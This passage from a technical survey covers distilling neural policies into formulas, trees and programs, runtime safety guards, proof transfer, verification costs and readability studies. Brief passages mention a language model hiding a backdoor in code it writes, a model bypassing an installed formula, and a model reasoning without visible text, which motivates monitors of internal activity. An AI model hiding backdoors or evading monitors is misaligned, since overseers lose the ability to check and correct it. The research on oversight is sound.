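A full cubic polynomial in n inputs has C(n + 3, 3) = (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 terms, including the constant.

| Inputs | Terms in a full cubic |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56 |
| 32 | 6,545 |
| 100 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 167,668,501 |
| 1,536 | 606,341,889 |

The last row uses the number of inputs to an MLP layer in the Qwen model. The layer also has 1,536 outputs, so a full set of cubics would need about 930 billion coefficients to replace about 41 million weights. A sparse fit would keep only a few of these terms but would have to select them from the whole list.

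Symbolic regression doesn't list every term in advance, but its search space grows even faster. With four arithmetic operators, five inputs and a constant, there are about 2 billion ways to arrange a formula with five operations and about 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to arrange one with ten. With 100 inputs, the count for five operations rises to about 5 × 10¹⁶. Many of these formulas are equivalent, and an evolutionary search tries only a tiny fraction of them, so the counts indicate the trend but not the running time.

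Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, ran into this limit when they used PySR to distil learned training rules, which are small networks that replace part of the procedure for training an agent. Distillation worked for a rule with seven inputs, worked poorly for one with eight, and failed for one with about 20, where the search returned almost constant formulas. They didn't try rules with memory, which would have needed over 380 variables.

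The difference between seven inputs and eight is less abrupt than it sounds. The successful rule's seven inputs are all calculated from two quantities, so the underlying problem is much smaller. In one of the two tests with eight inputs, the network itself had failed to learn, so there was little worth copying.

Some functions have no small decision tree, so no search could find one. The standard example is parity, which is true when a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a tree must check all n bits on every path and needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

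A smaller tree approximates parity poorly. Any leaf that doesn't check every bit covers equal numbers of odd and even strings, so it is right half the time. A tree with 1,000 leaves can therefore match parity on at most 50.05 per cent of 20-bit strings. A short program can compute parity by reading the bits one at a time and switching its answer at each 1. The size of a surrogate depends on the language it is written in as well as the function.

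Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove a surprisingly clean result about trees. Provided that the tests at the branches come from a simple family, exactly one of three things is true of any yes-or-no function:

- Trees can't approximate it to every desired accuracy.
- Trees can, but no limit on their depth holds for all data.
- Some fixed depth is enough for any desired accuracy and any distribution of inputs.

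One example is deciding whether a point lies inside a circle. If every test uses only the vertical coordinate, decision trees can't approximate the circle well. If the tests can use any straight line, trees can approximate it, but they must grow as data points get closer to the edge. If no data fall in a thin band around the edge, a fixed depth is enough, because the boundary of a polygon fits inside the band.

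The fixed depth may still be far too large to be useful. For example, parity on 20 bits is in the third group, and its tree has a depth of 20 and a million leaves. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard it is to find the tree.

### When a simpler version does better

Simplification sometimes improves behaviour outside the training data. It did for the Lorenz system, where the true law was short and the search included the operators needed to express it.

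In their bracket experiments, Friedman and colleagues also found that forcing an attention head to put all its attention on its top choice made the model slightly more accurate when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to look at only one earlier token, the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The original network put most of its attention there but spread some over other tokens, which became more of a problem with deeper nesting. Unlike the compression that made the models worse, forcing attention onto one token suited the task and didn't depend on the training data.

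A simple surrogate can also predict better than the network it approximates when the network extrapolates badly. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices from middle-income areas and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. In the richest tenth of areas, the formula's typical error was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the network. In the middle-income areas, the formula's error was 0.72 and the network's was 0.52. The formula's fidelity to the network was almost the same in both groups, with an R² of about 0.65, so fidelity could not be used to tell which would predict better.

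These improvements aren't reliable. Goldie and colleagues conclude from their tests that symbolic distillation is unlikely to improve performance, although some researchers had suggested that symbolic rules should generalise better than networks. Formulas distilled from the rule with seven inputs often did slightly better than the original in new environments, but so did neural-network copies of it. Two of the other formulas failed to produce valid numbers in new environments.

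## What does a proof about the formula establish about the system that runs?

A formula or program distilled from a policy can play three roles, and the same proof about it establishes something different about the running system in each. The formula or program can replace the network and choose every action, guard the network by overriding only the actions that might be unsafe, or merely explain a network that still chooses every action.

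If the formula replaces the network, the proof covers the policy that runs, provided the proof's assumptions hold. If the formula guards the network, the proof covers the combined system, but only for the property that the guard enforces. Proving that a guard keeps a cart on its rail doesn't show that the network balances the pole well or would be safe without the guard. If the formula only explains the network, the proof by itself establishes nothing about the system that runs. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a safety proof for a program "does not automatically lift" to the network behind it, because the network may do things that the program doesn't capture.

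A formula or program can be provably safe even when the network it was copied from is unsafe. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees to imitate networks that steer a small robot, and kept the ensembles that agreed with the network most often on 10,000 sampled states. One of the networks could drive the robot into a wall, but the ensembles copied from it were provably safe because they turned at the last step, where the network drove on. If the network had been left in control, the robot could still have hit the wall despite the proof about the trees. Jain and colleagues call the ensembles' safety a coincidence of training. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues also found a provably safe copy of an unsafe network,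 in a package-delivery task.

### How a guard works

Zhu and colleagues build a guard in two stages. They first fit a simple program to the network's actions. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program was −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω is its angular velocity. They then use a solver to look for a polynomial E of the state with three properties:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
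- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

Under the program's control, E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system stays in the region where E is zero or negative. Every unsafe state lies outside that region, so the system can't reach one.

While the system runs, the guard uses the equations of motion to predict where the network's next action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the region, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action. In both cases, the system stays inside the region.

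For example, suppose the state is a single number x, an action u changes it to x + u, and the program always sets u = −0.5x, which halves x. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and values beyond −2 or 2 are unsafe. E = x² − 1 has all three properties. If x is 0.8 and the network proposes u = 0.1, the next state would be 0.9, where E is negative, so the guard allows it. If the network proposes u = 0.5, the next state would be 1.3, where E is positive, so the guard substitutes the program's action, u = −0.4. This substitution was unnecessary, because 1.3 is not an unsafe state and the program could have recovered from there. With E = x² − 4, which also has the three properties, the guard would have allowed u = 0.5. How often a guard interferes therefore depends on which E the solver finds.

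If no single program works from every starting state, the method adds more programs, each with its own region. The cart and pole needed four programs. Zhu and colleagues tested their guards in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, and the guards prevented every failure. The table shows four of the fifteen systems.

| System | Failures without guard | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
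|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns support guarding a network instead of replacing it. The program alone is just as safe, but on the cart and pole it takes nearly three times as long to settle. The guarded network keeps nearly all of its speed there, because the guard changes only about one action in 2,800. The guard does worse on the oscillator, where the network kept crossing the boundary and about a quarter of the interventions blocked actions that would have been harmless.

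A guard is also quicker to rebuild than a network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole by 0.15 metres, producing a new guard took four minutes, while training a network of the size they used took at least 25 minutes. In 1,000 runs with the longer pole, the old network failed three times without the guard. The guard prevented such failures with only eight interventions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, simplified the guard further. Their guard for a quadcopter calculates a safe command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, and overrides the network's command if the two differ by more than 0.59. It needs no prediction of the next state and no long polynomial. Compared with guards made by Zhu and colleagues' method, the new ones added 2.2 times less running time, used 3.9 times less memory and intervened 1.5 times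 less often on average. But this design needs a stronger proof, which must cover every command within 0.59 of the safe one because the guard lets them all through.

### When a proof carries over to the network

The same issue arises without a guard. Suppose a proof shows that the formula is safe, and the network's action is never more than ε away from the formula's in any state. Start one copy of the system under each, from the same state, and let eₜ be the distance between their states after t steps. Two things can separate them further at the next step. The distance they already have can grow, by a factor of at most L, and the difference between their actions can add at most Bε. So:

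eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + Bε

The distance starts at zero, so after T steps:

distance ≤ Bε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = Bε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

B measures how strongly an action affects the next state. L measures how much a small displacement grows in one step under the formula's control, so we can compute it from the formula and the equations of motion without examining the network. When L = 1, the sum is BεT. The table uses B = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

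| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 5.8 | 9.5 million |

If the proof shows that the formula always keeps the cart at least 0.1 units from the end of its rail, then with L = 0.9 the network keeps it at least 0.05 units away, however long the run. With L = 1.1, the bound exceeds the 0.1-unit margin by the twelfth step. A proof about the formula therefore holds for the network over long runs only if the formula actively corrects disturbances and the proof shows that it stays clear of danger by some margin. A proof that the formula merely never fails establishes nothing about the network unless the two are identical.

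The argument is also of little use for policies that choose from a short list of actions, as most of the decision trees and rule lists described earlier do. If the only actions are full force left and full force right, two policies either agree exactly in a given state or differ by the maximum amount, so a small ε requires them to agree in every state.

A more direct approach is to treat the network as the formula plus an unknown disturbance no larger than ε, and to use a solver to prove that the formula stays safe under every such disturbance. Such a proof covers runs of any length. Zhu and colleagues' method can already handle bounded disturbances, such as the curve of a road. The approach would also suit the quadcopter guard, which enforces ε = 0.59 by overriding any command that differs from the formula's by more.

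### Why testing can't supply ε

Without such a guard, someone has to show that the bound ε holds in every state, and samples can't do that. The 3/n rule from the previous section limits how often the gap between the two policies exceeds ε. It doesn't limit how large the gap is when that happens, or how soon the system will reach a state where it does. For example, a network with five inputs can contain a bump that affects only a box one hundredth as wide as the full range of each input. The box fills one part in ten billion of the space, so a million random samples have a 99.99 per cent chance of missing it.

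Knowing how fast the gap can change would help in principle. Suppose each of the five inputs runs from −1 to 1, and changing all of them by up to δ changes the gap by at most 10δ. Even if the policies agreed exactly on every sample, a tester would need a sample within 0.005 of every possible input to rule out a gap above 0.05. That takes 200 values of each input, or 320 billion combinations.

A solver that can handle networks could prove the bound instead. This would be easier than proving the network safe outright, because the claim concerns a single decision and doesn't involve the equations of motion. The solver would check one step of the network, and the proof about the formula would cover behavior over many steps. This still might not work, since the smallest valid ε may be too large to be useful.

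### Bounds on the average

Some guarantees rely on averages, which samples can estimate. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a trained policy in an environment whose equations nobody has written down. From recorded runs, they train a network that sorts every state into one of a limited number of cells. They also learn the probabilities of moving between cells and a simpler policy that depends only on the current cell. The resulting model is small enough for programs such as PRISM, the checker used for the drones, to calculate the probability of a failure.

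Two averages describe how well this small model matches reality. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average distance between the real and the predicted chances of landing in each cell. If γ is the discount factor, then:

average difference in behaviour ≤ (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side limits how far the model can misjudge the discounted probability of an event such as a crash, averaged over the states that the simpler policy visits. With γ = 0.99, no error in the rewards and L_P = 0.001, the limit is 0.099, or 9.9 percentage points. If the model's average is 2 per cent for a crash, the true average could be almost 12 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 percentage point would require L_P to be about 0.0001.

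Delgrange and colleagues have a second bound, which covers individual states that share a cell, but it grows as the policy visits those states less often. For two states that each account for a thousandth of the policy's time, it is 2,000 times the first bound. It therefore guarantees almost nothing about rarely visited states, where many failures happen.

These bounds apply to the simpler policy when it runs in the real environment, so they support using it in place of the original policy but not as an explanation of the original. They also assume that the system keeps returning to the same states, as it does when every run ends in a restart, and that no cell mixes safe states with unsafe ones. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) later included the two averages in the training objective. This made distillation up to ten times faster, and the simpler policies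 matched or sometimes outperformed the originals.

Delgrange (2026) concedes in the position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of this kind are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but only because the training data included no forklifts there.

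### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof about a controlled system assumes a model of how the system moves. The pendulum proof replaces the true equations with polynomial approximations and treats the motion as constant within each hundredth of a second, which Zhu and colleagues note can be inaccurate for some systems. The guard meant to enforce the proof uses the same equations to predict the next state, so an error in them could invalidate the proof and also make the guard's predictions wrong. Jain and colleagues reduce this risk for their robot by using a model that allows more outcomes than the robot's real movements can produce. If no outcome in the model is unsafe, the robot is safe too, as long as the model includes everything that can happen. However, some of the failures found in the model may be impossible in reality.

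Proofs also assume that inputs such as the angle of a pole are measured correctly. If a camera misjudges the angle by ten degrees, the formula will respond correctly to the wrong angle. A proof can allow for measurement errors up to a fixed size, but that limit is hard to justify when the measurements come from a network that interprets images. Nobody knows how to specify exactly which images contain a pedestrian, for example.

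The property being proved may be wrong or incomplete. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that first reaches the break room after a million steps satisfies that requirement. Under the definition Putrich and colleagues use, a policy that goes in circles forever counts as safe. Neither definition is a mistake, but an overseer who reads only the word "safe" could easily expect more.

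Finally, solvers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, so a rule that applies when the sum of two inputs is at most 0.3 would apply to these inputs in the proof but not in the running program. A proof can still hold despite errors this small if it leaves a margin for them.

If the formula is installed inside a larger network, applying the proof to the whole system also requires assuming that the rest of the network can't bypass the formula. Somani's language model did bypass its formula.

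### Proving things about the network itself

A neural network can have some of the properties that motivate replacing it with a formula. In 2017, Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced input-convex neural networks, which are convex by construction. In the basic design, each layer after the first adds up the previous layer's outputs using only non-negative weights, then applies a convex, non-decreasing function such as max(0, x), so the sum and composition rules from the grammar for convex formulas apply layer by layer. The first layer's weights can have either sign, because a straight line is convex whichever way it slopes. If the first layer's weights are also non-negative, the network is non-decreasing in every input.

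A network like this offers the same guarantee as the grammar and can be far larger than any formula a search could find, but it isn't readable. The design also excludes many functions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network that uses max(0, x) and only non-negative weights is always convex, so it can't represent a score that rises and then levels off.

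Liu and colleagues instead allow weights of either sign and prove afterwards that the network is monotone. Take a small network with one input:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each of the two units is either on or off. The first adds 2 to the slope when it is on, and the second subtracts 1. The second is on only when x is above 1, and the first is always on there too, so the slope can be 0, 2 or 1 but never −1. The function therefore never falls, despite its negative weight. For a larger network, an integer program searches the possible combinations of on and off for the lowest slope. If that slope isn't negative, the network is monotone over the whole range of inputs.

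Checks that vary one input at a time can miss a violation. Liu and colleagues trained a network on criminal records to predict whether people would be arrested or convicted again, and encouraged it to give higher scores to people with more previous offences of four kinds. For one person in the data, the score behaved correctly when they varied each of the four counts separately. But a different combination of counts, none higher than that person's, produced a higher score. To remove such cases, they repeatedly multiplied the training penalty for negative slopes by ten until the network passed the integer program. On this dataset, the certified networks were right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for networks with non-negative weights.

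On a 48-core computer, the check took less than four seconds for a network with 100 units in its first layer. Exact answers become impractical at around 1,000 units, but the solver can stop early once it has shown that the lowest slope can't be negative, which is enough to prove the network monotone. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check the layers two at a time. Passing this check proves the whole network monotone, but some monotone networks fail it because not every pair of their layers is monotone.

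Proving that a network is safe as a policy is harder. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods into those that check a single decision and those that check a whole run. A single-decision check might test whether a robot with an obstacle directly ahead ever chooses to drive forward, for any sensor reading within a certain range. Single-decision methods are the most mature, and several tools can apply them to trained policies. They typically calculate limits on the network's outputs for a region of inputs, and split the region into smaller pieces if the limits are too wide. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, since the problem is NP-hard.

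Checking a whole run requires combining the network with the equations of motion, and the computed bounds get wider with every step. Marzari and colleagues report that this severely restricts the size of the systems these methods can handle. Most of the tools in their survey work on simple layered networks or on networks for images. The one entry for transformers covers only the effect of small changes to a single input, and they don't consider it ready for use on policies.

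### How much faster is a simpler policy to check?

Three studies compared ordinary networks with policies in a form that is easier to verify. In the first, Jain and colleagues tested tree ensembles on planning tasks as well as on the robot. In almost every task, the ensembles nearly always chose the same action as the network, and they were quicker to verify in all but one case.

Putrich and colleagues trained formula neural networks to imitate ordinary networks on 26 tasks. Each unit in the middle of a formula network combines simple conditions, such as "y is at most 5", with "and" or "or", and the last layer adds up a score for each action. Verification finished within 24 hours for only 5 of the ordinary networks, compared with 12 of the formula networks that learned which action to choose and 16 of those that learned the score of every action.

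In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues divided the possible states into boxes and used a separate linear formula in each. They trained their policies in this form from the start, so there was no network to imitate. They compared how long these policies took to verify with how long two existing tools, Verisig 2.0 and Polar, took to verify ordinary networks.

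| Comparison | Ordinary network | Simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles, some tasks | Unfinished after 12 hours | Sometimes seconds |
| Formula neural network, largest gain | 22,528 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Piecewise-linear policy, largest gain (Verisig 2.0) | 1,443 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| The same task with Polar | 157 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Piecewise-linear policy, cart and pole | Both tools failed | 151 seconds |

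Tian and colleagues claim in their abstract that their policies are up to 438 times faster to verify. That figure comes from the third row, where the gain over the better of the two tools is 48 times. Their hardest task was a quadrotor described by 12 numbers. Verifying their policy for 15 steps took 1,054 seconds, while both tools ran out of time after two steps. But this policy had only one box, so each of its three controls was set by a single linear formula. The result shows how much easier linear controllers are to verify, and that this task did not need a complicated network.

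Faster verification often means finding out sooner that a policy is unsafe. Most of the formula neural networks that Putrich and colleagues managed to check were unsafe, and only four of the 16 in the more successful group were safe. The ordinary networks used as teachers were often unsafe too. Simple simulation found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 whose verification ran out of time. The copies that learned every action's score were more often provably safe, but in some tasks they reached the goal less often than their teachers, by as much as 70 percentage points. Putrich and colleagues chose which policies to report by how often they reached the goal in the performance comparison and by whether they were safe in the verification comparison, so the policy that does well in one may not be the one that does well in the other.

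### Cheaper proofs about code

An overseer who relies on a formula or a guard also relies on the software that runs it. Proofs about software used to take a great deal of effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The effort required is falling now that language models can write machine-checkable proofs.

Similar proofs could show that a guard's code calculates E correctly, including the effects of rounding, and that no command reaches the motors without passing through the guard. These proofs would make it easier to replace or guard a network with confidence. They would help much less when a formula only explains a network, because the network may behave differently from the formula, and a better proof about the formula doesn't reduce that difference.

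Making proofs easier to produce also does not improve the equations of motion, the sensors or the choice of property. If a guard's equations describe a robot carrying nothing, a proof that the guard's code follows those equations remains valid when someone loads a heavy box onto the robot, but the robot may tip over.

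## Can people oversee a system better once they have the formula?

A computer can check many programs that people can't understand. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, ran a model checker on decision trees too large for people to read in full. People also often understand rules that no solver can prove anything about, such as a rubric for judging whether an essay's argument is clear. An overseer needs understanding as well as proofs, because a person has to choose which properties to prove and notice the problems that nobody thought to check for.

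### A sine in the multiplication table

Tan and colleagues used symbolic regression to study how a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, does arithmetic. They treated the whole model as a black box. For multiplication, they asked it for the product of two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, extracted the number from each reply, and had PySR look for a formula that gave the same answers. The scoring rule selected this one:

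answer = x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

Without the fraction, the formula would be x₀x₁, which is correct. The correct formula was on the frontier for multiplication, addition and Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but each time the scoring rule selected a more complicated one. Tan and colleagues infer that the model gets these tasks mostly right, with some systematic errors.

The multiplication formula is short enough to test this idea by hand. For 896 of the 900 possible values of x₀, the fraction changes the product by at most about 1 per cent, and usually by far less. The exceptions are 132, 223, 842 and 933. For these values, 31.3 sin x₀ is almost exactly 1.66, so the fraction's denominator is close to zero and the fraction is huge. For 132 × 500, the formula gives about −264,000 instead of 66,000.

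Llama more likely got one or two questions badly wrong, or the extraction step picked the wrong number out of a reply, because it is hard to imagine a way of multiplying that fails on just these four numbers. One answer that is off by hundreds of thousands can make up most of the average error, so a formula that matches that answer scores much better. The sines of whole numbers are scattered between −1 and 1, so a formula can use them to change its output for one number but not for its neighbours. The formula may therefore reflect a real mistake, but the sine is probably an artefact of the search. Someone could check by asking Llama to multiply by each of the four numbers, then repeating the search with new questions.

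The formula for counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits is also strange, because it uses only the first four. Either the last two digits have little effect on Llama's output or the search failed to find their effect. Changing only those two digits in a few strings would show which. Tan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may be related to a theoretical result that transformers with limited precision can't, in general, count exactly when inputs can be arbitrarily long. But that result doesn't explain errors here, because there are only 64 strings of six binary digits.

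Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For Llama, one alternative is a calculator whose answers include a few errors. If PySR also returns sines for the calculator, the sines it returned for Llama are not evidence of how Llama multiplies.

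### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could replace them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, they distilled existing neural policies into about 40,000 simpler ones, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks, for tasks ranging from balancing a pole to Atari games.

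Kohler and colleagues wanted to measure how easily a person could work out what a policy will do. They estimated the effort of working through a single decision separately from the effort of reading the whole policy, since a decision tree uses only one of its paths at a time. For a single decision, they used the time a computer takes to choose an action, and for the whole policy, the program's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrote each policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores however large they were.

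One of their programs drives the underpowered car in Mountain Car. It calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

- **Push left:** 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- **Don't push:** −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- **Push right:** −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at 0.03, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the program pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can work this out in a minute or two. The strategy is to push roughly the way the car is already moving so that it rocks higher each time. Seeing that strategy takes more thought than the arithmetic, and neither measurement reflects this difficulty.

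Trees were easier to read than networks when readability was measured by running time, which agrees with earlier studies of people. When it was measured by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network offered the best combination of reward and readability in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the simpler policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state. Smaller and faster networks were also much quicker to verify.

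This is reasonable evidence that the measurements rank broad types of policy sensibly, but Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants of their own. The measurements also don't account for what the variables mean. Swapping the names of position and velocity throughout the Mountain Car program would mislead readers without changing its running time or size. Llama's multiplication formula would also score very well, since a computer can evaluate a sine almost instantly. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, because nobody will read a program of several megabytes, but people may still fail to understand a tiny one.

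### What people can do with a tree or a program

When researchers do recruit people, they usually show them a policy and a state and ask which action the policy would choose. For example, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study that gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of rules and a small network for balancing a pole, and asked them to trace each one for five states.

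*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a similar study of simulated driving, which compared a decision tree, a written paragraph and a network. People predicted the car's acceleration and lane changes more easily and quickly from the tree and the paragraph than from the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Information about the driving situation helped people work faster with the network but slowed them slightly with the tree and the paragraph. Perhaps people using the tree or the paragraph followed the rules mechanically, without needing to think about traffic.

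The best format also depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study of 231 people who received explanations as text, trees or programs. Those with little experience of computer science predicted actions better from one version of the text than from a tree or program. Preferences shifted toward trees and programs as experience increased. People tended to prefer text even when it might not help them predict accurately, so asking them whether an explanation feels useful is a poor way to test whether it works.

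These tasks test whether people can follow an explanation, rather than whether they know what the system will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, participants watched two simulated rescue robots and were instructed to choose a robot's next move "according to the explanation". If the explanation is wrong about the robot, someone who understands it perfectly will predict the wrong move.

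*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) adds a test of trust. Participants watch pairs of game clips, one with the original network playing and one with its surrogate, and rate how much they trust each player's decisions on a five-point scale. Higher trust isn't always better, because an overseer should trust a reliable policy more than an unreliable one. A readable surrogate that made people trust both equally would do harm.

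An experiment closer to an overseer's job would be to plant a fault in a policy, give half the participants the formula and the other half only recordings of the policy's behaviour, and count how many in each group find and fix the fault. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a distilled policy. Most of the evidence that reading helps comes from researchers examining their own systems. Gao and colleagues, for example, read a small circuit for closing brackets and correctly predicted that long lists would make the model fail, but they are experts and had spent a long time with the model.

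### Names that don't match what they track

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that symbolic models are no more interpretable than neural networks of similar complexity. One well-known symbolic model is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the model would work the same way if someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings. It could equally describe how the season affects a bedroom's temperature and how much its owner exercises, and how both affect the owner's sleep and the next day's work.

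For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. Calling a variable "tree" doesn't make it track trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as working out what a neuron responds to. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

The argument applies directly to some distilled formulas. The surrogates in *ReShap* choose moves in Atari games using 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen. A reader can easily follow a branch that compares the seventh number with 0.3, but the branch doesn't explain anything until someone finds out what that number measures. Qian and colleagues have a language model describe the surrogates in words, which adds names that could be wrong.

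The argument is weaker when the inputs come from known instruments. In the cart-and-pole equations, θ is the pole's angle because its value comes from a sensor, or in this case the simulator, so the name has a basis outside the formula. A sensor may be faulty, but engineers know how to test for that.

A model's size also affects how well people can understand it. Wentworth compares models of equal complexity, but the point of distillation is to find a simpler one. Suppose a formula has five unlabelled constants and a network for the same task has 5,000. Working out what the five constants do is easier. If the formula had a trillion constants and the network had a quadrillion, the difference would hardly matter, because people could understand neither. Even a short description of every variable wouldn't help much if there were a billion of them.

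Critics also reply that people can check a program's behaviour even when its names are misleading. Suppose a variable called "tree" is true whenever a picture contains enough green pixels. Someone who reads the code can predict that the variable will be false for bare trees in winter and true for a green car. Wentworth would say that the variable is therefore not interpretable as a tree detector. That is true, but the reader discovered it by reading the program, and the same discovery in a large network might take weeks of experiments. Simple code makes it easier to test whether a variable tracks what its name suggests.

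Solvers don't rely on names. A proof that an output never exceeds 10 holds whether the output is called "force" or "x1", but the name matters when someone decides whether 10 is a safe limit.

### Writing a new program instead

An overseer may not need to understand the original network if a readable replacement can do the same job. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, an online essay, proposes having a language model write a program that people can understand, then using that program instead of the model. We can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because we can check each step. Similarly, people who don't play chess well can't check a chess move, but if a language model wrote a readable chess program, they could inspect the program and then trust its moves.

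The essay's main example is medical advice. Testing can make it unlikely that a language model will recommend homeopathy, but nobody can try every prompt. With a program made of explicit rules, it might be possible to prove that no input leads to that recommendation.

A commenter offers a neat argument for this approach by comparing two problems:

- **Explaining:** given a network, produce an explanation of how it works.
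- **Rewriting:** given a network, produce any program that does the task about as well, together with an explanation of that program.

Rewriting a network as a program people understand is at most as hard as explaining the network, because a network that has been explained is already such a program. Rewriting may be much easier, because the new program can have any structure. A chess program could combine a standard search through possible moves with 1,000 short functions that detect features such as a well-protected king, and use a small network only to weigh those features, which would leave less to explain.

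The argument is sound, but the two solutions serve different purposes. Rewriting helps only if the new program replaces the old network. If the old network has already caused an accident, investigators can't learn why by studying a different program that does the same job.

Other commenters doubt that good readable programs exist for hard tasks. One argues that intelligence may consist of a vast number of messy rules of thumb, so a readable program for general intelligence would be much harder to build than a neural network. Another says that even judging whether a review is positive takes more and more hand-written rules, which fail on unusual cases and would probably be less reliable than a small network trained from scratch.

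The essay's author replies that the main drawback of such programs has been the labour of writing them, which many language models could now do. The author also argues that if no understandable program can do a task, nobody will fully explain a network that does it. That may be right, but even a partial explanation of a network can help an overseer a lot, while a program that handles only half the cases can't replace the network.

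The program's author also has to be reasonably trustworthy, because a capable language model could hide a backdoor that reviewers miss. The essay acknowledges this risk but suggests that making a model safe enough to write code is easier than making one safe enough to act freely in the world.

Wentworth's objection also applies to the medical example. If the program can only choose from a list of treatments, leaving homeopathy off the list is enough to prove that the program never recommends it. But patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and turning those words into inputs such as "chest pain: yes" probably requires a neural network. If the network gets a patient's symptoms wrong, the program will apply sensible rules to incorrect inputs.

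### Translating activity into text

Some researchers now try to read a network's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Complete accounts have proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

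One reason for the change is that, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less than it used to, so the team sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

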